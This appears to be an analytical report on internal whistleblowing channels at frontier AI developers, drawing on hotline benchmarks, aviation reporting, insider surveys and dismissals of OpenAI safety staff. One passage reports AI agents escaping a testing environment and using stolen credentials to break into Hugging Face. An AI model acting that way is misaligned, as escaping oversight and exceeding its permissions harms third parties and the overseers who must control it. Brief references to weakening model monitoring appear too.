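NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) has the largest set of figures, covering 2.37 million reports made in 2025 to 4,052 organizations with about 77 million employees. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in presenting a high number of reports as healthy, though Stubben and Welch's results give that view some support.

| Measure | Median in 2025 |
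| --- | --- |
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
| Reports per 100 employees, where the organization tracks only web and telephone reports | 1.06 |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | 55% |
| Share of anonymous reports whose author later returned to the system | 31% |
| Share of allegations the organization substantiated | 44% |
| Days to close a case | 28 |

The middle 80% of organizations received between 0.3 and 13.6 reports per 100 employees. The data exclude organizations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so the typical hotline probably receives fewer reports than the table suggests. An AI company with 500 staff and an ordinary reporting rate would get about eight reports and would be excluded.

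The figure for the share of anonymous reports is probably about right, since Safecall (2026), a competing vendor, puts it at 56%. The time to close a case rose by a third, from 21 days in 2024 to about 28 days.

### Are anonymous reports less reliable?

In NAVEX's data, the median organization substantiated, or found at least partly correct, 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. The gap has been about this size for several years. These rates exclude cases that the organization closed for lack of information. Anonymous reports probably end that way more often, which would make the real gap wider.

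Some of the gap may come from what people choose to report anonymously. Only 8% of reports about data privacy were anonymous, and organizations substantiated 74% of all data privacy reports. Discrimination is much harder to prove. 40% of reports about it were anonymous, and organizations substantiated 32% of all discrimination reports. Anonymity is not the only factor, however, because organizations substantiated a larger share of web reports than telephone reports (39% against 33%), even though web reports were more often anonymous (71% against 50%).

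Unanswered follow-up questions probably matter too, since about 69% of anonymous reporters never return to the system.

Anonymous reports are still worth accepting. Out of 100 reports, 55 would be anonymous and 45 named. At the median rates, a company would substantiate about 19 of the anonymous reports and 22 or 23 of the named ones. If it refused anonymous reports and none of the anonymous reporters were willing to give their names, it would lose about 45% of the reports it could have substantiated.

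The substantiation rate records what a company decided, which may differ from what happened. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues analyzed more than two million reports and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports than firsthand ones. Secondhand reports were nearly twice as likely to be substantiated, according to Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025). Managers seemed to think that people who passed on someone else's account wanted to help and had already checked it.

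Managers probably suspect that a firsthand reporter has a grievance, since hearsay is unlikely to be twice as accurate as direct observation. This is mildly encouraging for the engineer, who may want to hide that she was at the meeting where her manager dropped the test result. A report that doesn't claim firsthand knowledge may lose less credibility than she fears.

### How many safety reports should a developer expect?

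Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 staff. At the overall median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees, it would receive about 83 reports a year. The median for organizations with 2,500 to 5,999 staff is lower, at 1.01, which gives about 51. (It was 0.92 a year earlier, according to NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025).)

Most of these reports would not be about dangerous models. Across the organizations in NAVEX's data, 48% of reports were about workplace conduct, such as harassment and discrimination. The closest category to technical safety, "Product Quality and Safety", made up 0.69%. At 83 reports a year, that share comes to 0.57 reports a year, or about one every 21 months.

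If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the probability of a year with none is e^−λ. The last row of the table assumes that at an AI developer, technical safety makes up ten times its usual share of reports. This is plausible because retail and health care organizations dominate the data.

| Assumption | All reports per year | Safety reports per year | Chance of no safety reports in a year |
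| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall median rate | 83 | 0.57 | 57% |
| Median rate for organizations of similar size | 51 | 0.35 | 71% |
| Overall median rate, with ten times the usual share about safety | 83 | 5.7 | 0.3% |

In the first two rows, a year without a safety report is the most likely outcome even if the channel works normally, but in the last row it would be alarming. No published figures show which row is closest to the truth.

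If distrust stops 90% of safety reports, the expected number in the first row falls from 0.57 to 0.057, and the chance of a year with no safety reports rises from 57% to 94%. A director who initially considers trust and distrust equally likely should, after one such year, put the probability of distrust at 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.57), or about 63%. After five such years, it would be about 93%.

But this assumes that the company has the same number of problems either way. A company with full trust and 90% fewer problems would also average 0.057 safety reports a year, so an observer could not tell it from the distrusted company, however many years passed without a report.

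NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* describes compliance officers whose leadership teams nevertheless aimed for zero hotline reports. It points out that a company can easily reach that goal by not telling staff about the hotline. It also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

The number of personnel complaints is a partial check on whether staff would use the channel to report safety problems. If the developer receives 40 a year and no safety reports, its staff evidently know that the channel exists, but they may trust it to deal with a rude manager and not with an executive who is pushing for a launch. How the company describes the channel also matters. In NAVEX's data, the organizations with the fewest reports receive an unusually large share about accounting, perhaps because staff think the hotline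 is only for that. A developer that advertises its channel mainly as a place to report catastrophic risks could receive no reports of less serious problems, such as a missing test.

### What predicts internal reporting and retaliation

Weak governance seems to discourage people from reporting internally. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue companies that defraud the US government and keep part of the money recovered. Only 50% of the whistleblowers who sued had reported internally before they contacted regulators, a smaller share than among successful SEC whistleblowers. They were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate.

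The whistleblowers may have judged their employers correctly. But the sample includes only people who eventually sued, and the prospect of a reward may have led some of them to skip the internal channel.

*Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Personal traits, working conditions and the type of wrongdoing were all more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they did. Surveys that ask employees what they would do therefore do not reliably predict behavior. Retaliation depended mostly on the workplace, such as whether supervisors supported the person who reported, so an employee can learn more about her risk from how her company treated earlier critics than from her own record.

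Hotline data are a poor measure of how common retaliation is. In 2025, retaliation was the subject of 1.2% of the reports in NAVEX's data, and organizations substantiated only 16% of those, compared with 44% of allegations in general. Retaliation is hard to prove, but organizations also have a reason not to substantiate it, because doing so means finding that they broke their own promise not to retaliate against the reporter.

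### A recipient that cannot punish anyone

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works very differently from a company hotline. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation use it to report hazards and mistakes, including their own. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to discipline the people who file them.

The system was created after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, then set up a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over as a neutral recipient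 of the reports in 1976.

A report goes through the system in four steps:

1. The pilot describes what happened and puts her name and contact details on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call her with questions.
3. They return the strip to her with a date stamp, as proof that she filed, and remove other identifying details from the report.
4. They add the report to a public database and send out alerts about urgent hazards.

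The reports are confidential at first and become anonymous only after the analysts have had a chance to ask questions. This avoids much of the trouble company hotlines have when reporters never log in again.

The pilot also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it may still record the violation but will not fine her or suspend her license, provided that she filed within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and she has had no other violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents are excluded, and NASA passes those reports on with names attached. The immunity gives people a strong reason to report their own errors, whereas an ordinary hotline offers nothing similar to someone who forgot to run a test.

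NASA warns that the number of reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. ASRS also doesn't settle individual cases. A similar body for AI could tell every developer that tests tend to go missing when a project changes hands, but it would not hold back the engineer's launch, and it would not give immunity to a manager who dropped the test on purpose.

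Removing identifying details would also be harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of US flights take off every day, so a report of a misread altitude could come from almost any crew. Only a few companies train frontier models, and each releases a handful a year. A report that a developer skipped a biological weapons test before a spring launch might identify the company, the model and the team.

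### How far the findings apply to AI developers

Soltes's findings about broken hotlines probably apply almost unchanged to frontier AI developers. More than 90% of the companies in his sample used an outside vendor, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and a dead link has the same effect at any company.

The evidence on anonymous reports applies best to claims that an investigator can check against records, such as a missing test. In NAVEX's data, organizations substantiated 69% of reports about product quality and safety, one of the higher rates, although only 18% of those reports were anonymous. A complaint that a model is too dangerous to release is more like the parking lot question, where companies gave opposite answers after reading the same words. For such complaints, a low substantiation rate might only mean that executives disagree with their researchers.

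The benchmarks are less useful for small expert teams. A cashier who reports theft may be one of hundreds of people who could have seen it, but a safety researcher who reports a problem may be one of four, which makes her easier to identify. Some people who would have reported at a retailer will therefore stay silent on such a team. On the other hand, researchers are used to arguing openly about technical problems, so a developer may fix many of them without anyone filing a report.

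Employees with equity also have more to lose by reporting. An employee with a 5% chance of losing $2 million in shares faces an expected loss of $100,000, more than many workers in the hotline data earn in a year. But her shares also give her a reason to want the company to avoid a disaster, which might make her more willing to report internally and less willing to go to the press. None of these studies measured either effect.

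Lawsuits and fines are a poor measure of success for a channel meant to prevent catastrophes. A company that ignores reports of harassment will probably be sued within a few years. A developer could ignore reports of skipped safety tests for much longer without being sued, because most of those tests would have found nothing wrong.

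## Whether staff at AI developers know, trust and use the channels

If an AI developer's hotline receives few reports, its staff may have little to report, settle problems openly, or be afraid to use it. There is little public evidence about which is true. Most of it comes from interviews by an advocacy group and from disputes that became public because somebody lost a job.

Before the engineer with the missing test files an anonymous report, she has to know that the channel exists, believe that it will hide her identity, and expect a report to change something. As an invented example, suppose 100 employees have a serious concern that they won't raise openly. If 80% of them know about the channel, 60% of those believe it is anonymous, and half of those expect a report to change something and file one, the company receives 24 reports. Telling everyone about the channel would raise the number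 to 30. Raising the last share from half to 80%, perhaps by publicizing what earlier reports achieved, would raise it to about 38. A company that sees only the 24 reports can't tell which problem to fix.

### Interviews with insiders

The AI Whistleblower Initiative interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. A large share did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or that the channel was a trap.

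The initiative also quotes an anonymous survey of insiders. One respondent was not "well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures" and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

The initiative did not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organization are probably more suspicious of their employer than their colleagues are. If 20% of a developer's staff distrusted its channel and were three times as likely as the others to give an interview, they would make up 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%, of the people interviewed.

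The finding about awareness is harder to dismiss, because people with a grievance have more reason than most to look up the reporting procedure. If they did not know it, their colleagues may have known even less. But SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, after the interviews, requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights. Awareness has probably improved among safety staff since then, though perhaps less among contractors.

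According to one former insider, managers automatically learned when an employee took a training course on internal whistleblowing. If so, an employee at that company could attract suspicion just by finding out how to report. The company could fix this by requiring everyone to take the course, since attendance would then reveal nothing.

AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and has a five-minute core part and an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels are available. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

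The survey's organizers, like the operators of an anonymous hotline, want to know that respondents are genuine without knowing who they are. They recruit through links they can trust, ask trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and look for inconsistent responses. They promise to collect no metadata, but on the same page they say they monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. They may mean only data such as how long someone spends on a question, but the contradiction might still deter a nervous employee from taking part.

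Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI will not rank companies. This should encourage honest answers, but a recruit may be unable to tell whether staff trust OpenAI's channel more than Google's.

### One Anthropic employee's view

The Anthropic employee who described the company's reporting channel in 2024 said they would probably never use it, because they would normally raise a worry about a breach of the RSP in the most appropriate company chat channel, usually one open to all staff. Colleagues occasionally did this when they "just wanted to check" something. The employee was confident that the company would welcome more serious concerns too, and said staff saw the formal policy as something they could actually use.

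This person knew the channel existed and expected a fair hearing. They clicked through the form as far as the text box, then stopped because they did not want to file a nuisance report.

Others in the discussion were less confident that reports would get a fair hearing. At the time, staff who distrusted the RSO could report to the board, where Daniela Amodei was responsible for handling reports. She is Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. One participant wanted a board member who was not a relative. The employee in the discussion said they would be comfortable raising a concern directly with either sibling, but would suggest adding another board member as an option.

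The account is good evidence that some staff at Anthropic felt able to raise problems openly in 2024. But it comes from someone willing to discuss their employer's reporting system in public, and an anonymous channel is mainly for people who are less willing to speak openly. It is weak evidence about, for example, a new employee on a work visa who thinks a senior colleague has hidden a test result.

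### How often staff use the channels

Counts of reports would help, but according to the initiative, no major AI developer was publishing any in July 2025. That December, Transformer reported that OpenAI had not committed to publishing statistics on the use of its channels.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic each published the number of reports they received, the figures would be hard to compare. OpenAI's Integrity Line accepts reports about anything from harassment to worries about a launch, while Anthropic's RSP process accepts only reports of breaches of that one policy. A year with no reports would therefore be very strange for OpenAI, given its size, but unremarkable for Anthropic's process.

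### Silence in meetings and in surveys

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% fear of losing equity.

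The 82% figure is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so it would count an engineer who privately doubted a sales claim. It is also unclear how many respondents worked at frontier developers. And 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability work, so the survey may have attracted people who were already worried.

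An engineer who says nothing in a meeting with her manager might still file an anonymous report that evening. If the survey is roughly right, it supports having an anonymous channel but does not show whether anyone uses one.

Some staff may stay silent because they doubt that anyone would act. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to do anything about them. The study was not about frontier developers, where safety researchers often have more influence. Even there, a researcher who has repeatedly objected to a launch without success may reasonably doubt that an anonymous report would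 achieve more.

If a developer asked its staff whether they trust the channel, the answers might be too favorable. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a global consulting firm where employees rated several themes in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer in the same session. In 9 to 18 of the 44 sessions (20–41%), depending on what counted as a favorable rating, the employee rated a theme favorably and later voiced a substantive concern about it. Employees also tended to soften their criticism, in ways that depended on how legitimate they thought the exercise was.

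If 85% of a developer's staff tick "I trust the Integrity Line", some of them probably have reservations they haven't mentioned. A more useful question might be whether staff had a safety concern in the past year that they did not raise, and what stopped them, because it is about something that happened rather than an attitude.

Staff on a small team may not answer honestly when asked whether they have held back a concern. An old survey technique gives them deniability. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the person held back a concern. If the true share of people who did is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.5 + 0.5*p*. If 62% of 200 employees answer "yes", the estimate of *p* is (0.62 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 24%. The coin flip makes this estimate less precise, with a 95% confidence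 interval of about 11% to 37%.

### Concerns that reached journalists instead

AIWI has collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies took concerns anonymously to journalists. Six were about OpenAI and five about xAI.

One of the OpenAI cases resembles the engineer's complaint. In April 2025, a year after the Integrity Line opened, insiders told the press that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. They also said the company had tested earlier versions of the models rather than the ones it released. It is unclear whether anyone had also reported this through the Integrity Line.

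AIWI concludes that in each of these cases there was no internal channel for the concern, or the channels were inadequate or part of the problem. The evidence does not support so broad a conclusion. The cases come from public sources, and AIWI did not ask the companies about them. Anonymous sources also have a reason not to tell reporters about an earlier internal report, because the company could use that detail to identify them.

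According to AIWI, members of xAI's safety team raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and the company did not act on them. If that account is correct, their colleagues had good reason to think that another internal report would change nothing.

AIWI also describes six named whistleblowers at companies including Facebook, Google, Tesla and OpenAI. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in each case the company changed something. These cases can't be used to estimate how often internal channels fail, because they exclude concerns that were resolved internally. If a company resolved 95 of every 100 concerns internally and the other five became public, every public case would still show an internal failure, as these six do.

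How OpenAI investigates leaks might also affect whether its staff believe its channel is anonymous. AIWI reports that in February 2026 the company's security team was using a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal chat messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news articles based on leaks with internal communications and work out which employees had access to the leaked information.

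OpenAI has legitimate reasons to trace leaks, and nothing suggests that it has used this tool on Integrity Line reports. But the method would work just as well on the text of a report, and an employee who has heard about the tool can't check how the company uses it. That strengthens the case for restoring OpenAI's old ban on seeking out anonymous reporters.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

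In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the hack. Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

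OpenAI said the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it cited "a thorough investigation" in a public statement quoted by CBS News (*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not publicly specify what any of the three had done.

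Each of them gave a different account of the reason:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working on a commitment between companies to keep it possible to monitor what models are doing. He said he had consulted his managers, executives and board members, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
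- Wang said the reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access, and it had not done so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about a technique that might make models harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their work. They said they had also heard rumors about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but that nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it.

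They worried most about the effect on remaining staff. They wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone dismissed, everyone was "left guessing where the line is". They asked OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to explain how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Wang wrote on social media that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

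OpenAI replied that the dismissals of the three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI gave NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

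It is unknown whether any of the three had used a formal reporting channel. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues describe ordinary working conversations with managers, executives and directors, but do not mention the Integrity Line. Compliance can send an AI Safety Concern to two of the bodies they wrote to after losing their jobs, so the letter went directly to people whom a report might have reached. The case is therefore not direct evidence of how OpenAI treats people who use the line.

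The case could still affect whether other people use the reporting channel. A researcher who hears about it doesn't know whether the three people OpenAI dismissed broke a serious rule, and may decide that any contact with sensitive information is now dangerous. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, including fairness to those three, but it could tell staff which rules it was enforcing without describing anyone's conduct.

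Wang's account, if accurate, is particularly discouraging because she had promptly reported her own mistake. Under the US aviation reporting system, a pilot who does that usually avoids a penalty. An OpenAI employee who forgot to run a safety test might hear of Wang's case and decide not to report the mistake. OpenAI disputes the three researchers' version of events, so it may have dismissed her for another reason.

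Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it. As AIWI's founder, Koch has an interest in arguing that companies can't be left to police themselves. The timing was awkward, since Altman had endorsed giving evaluators employee-like access on 12 September. But the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR seems to have been wrong, because the company announced an agreement with METR and three other assessors in November.

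### Other dismissals and departures

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of a planned "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They do not say whether she used a formal channel. An anonymous channel would probably not have helped her much, because colleagues already knew her position.

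The timing of the dismissals in both OpenAI cases is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because safety staff often disagree with their employers. If half of them object to some decision in any two-month period, then about half of those dismissed for unrelated reasons will have objected in the two months before. A stronger test would compare dismissal rates for staff who object and staff who do similar work but don't. OpenAI could make that comparison, though with so few dismissals the result might be inconclusive.

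In an older case, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo about protecting the company's secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He shared it with board members after a major security incident. According to his account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo and told him that worrying about such espionage was racist and unconstructive.

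This is Aschenbrenner's account of a dispute that ended in his dismissal, but it bears more directly on internal reporting than the other cases because he says the company punished him for taking a security concern to its own directors. Under the January 2026 policy, a safety concern can reach a board committee through Compliance. An employee who remembers Aschenbrenner's account may want to know whether she can also go to the committee directly.

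An Anthropic researcher also resigned publicly, partly because of the Hugging Face hack, and then gave dire warnings about where AI was heading, NPR reports. It is unclear whether the researcher tried an internal channel first. Doing so might not have helped, because the hack happened at another company and a worry about the whole industry is not a breach of Anthropic's RSP. The resignation is therefore poor evidence that the researcher distrusted the reporting channel, which was not meant for such complaints.

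### What silence means

A reporting channel may be little used because staff argue in the open, an innocent explanation that OpenAI and at least one Anthropic employee have offered in much the same form. OpenAI's policy treats ordinary discussion as usually the best way to settle a safety concern. When Axios asked about the Right to Warn letter in 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial".

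There is some evidence for this. In June 2024, only four current OpenAI employees signed that letter, all anonymously. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July 2026 calling for slower AI development. The three researchers also wrote that until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They were criticizing the company at the time, so they had little reason to flatter it.

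But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than accusing a manager of dropping a test. An open culture works best for concerns that many people share. The engineer's complaint is about a specific decision by someone senior, and she may turn out to be wrong. She might be comfortable debating the pace of AI in a company chat but unwilling to post that complaint there.

Staff who expect subtle penalties are also hard to reassure. If an employee files a report and then misses a promotion, she may never learn whether the two were connected. A company can show that it has not dismissed anyone for reporting, but it can't easily show that no manager has ever held a report against someone. Staff may therefore keep fearing retaliation at a company where none occurs, and managers who do retaliate can deny it indefinitely.

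Other signs can help to separate openness from fear when a channel receives few safety reports.

| Sign | If staff raise problems openly | If staff are afraid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named employees challenge safety decisions internally | Often | Rarely |
| Safety concerns reach the press anonymously | Rarely | Often |
| People mention a safety concern for the first time when they leave | Rarely | Often |
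| People who objected by name are still there, and have won promotions, two years later | About as often as their colleagues | Less often than their colleagues |

The public signs at OpenAI conflict. The petition suggests openness, while the six anonymous press cases suggest that some people did not trust the internal routes or had tried them without success. OpenAI also attracts more press attention than its competitors, so concerns raised there may be more likely to become news. For Anthropic, there is very little public evidence beyond one employee's confident account. Only the companies can see the last two signs.

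The October dismissals are an unplanned test of whether OpenAI staff trust the Integrity Line, but the number of safety reports alone won't answer that question. Reports might rise because people who used to argue openly now prefer to hide their names, which would make the channel look healthier even though the culture around it had got worse. Or they might fall because people have stopped trusting the company with any kind of concern.

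Complaints about harassment and expenses can serve as a baseline for safety reports. If those complaints stay level after October while safety reports fall, staff may have stopped trusting the line with safety concerns in particular. If safety reports rise and more of them are anonymous, the company should find out whether its researchers are also speaking up less in meetings.
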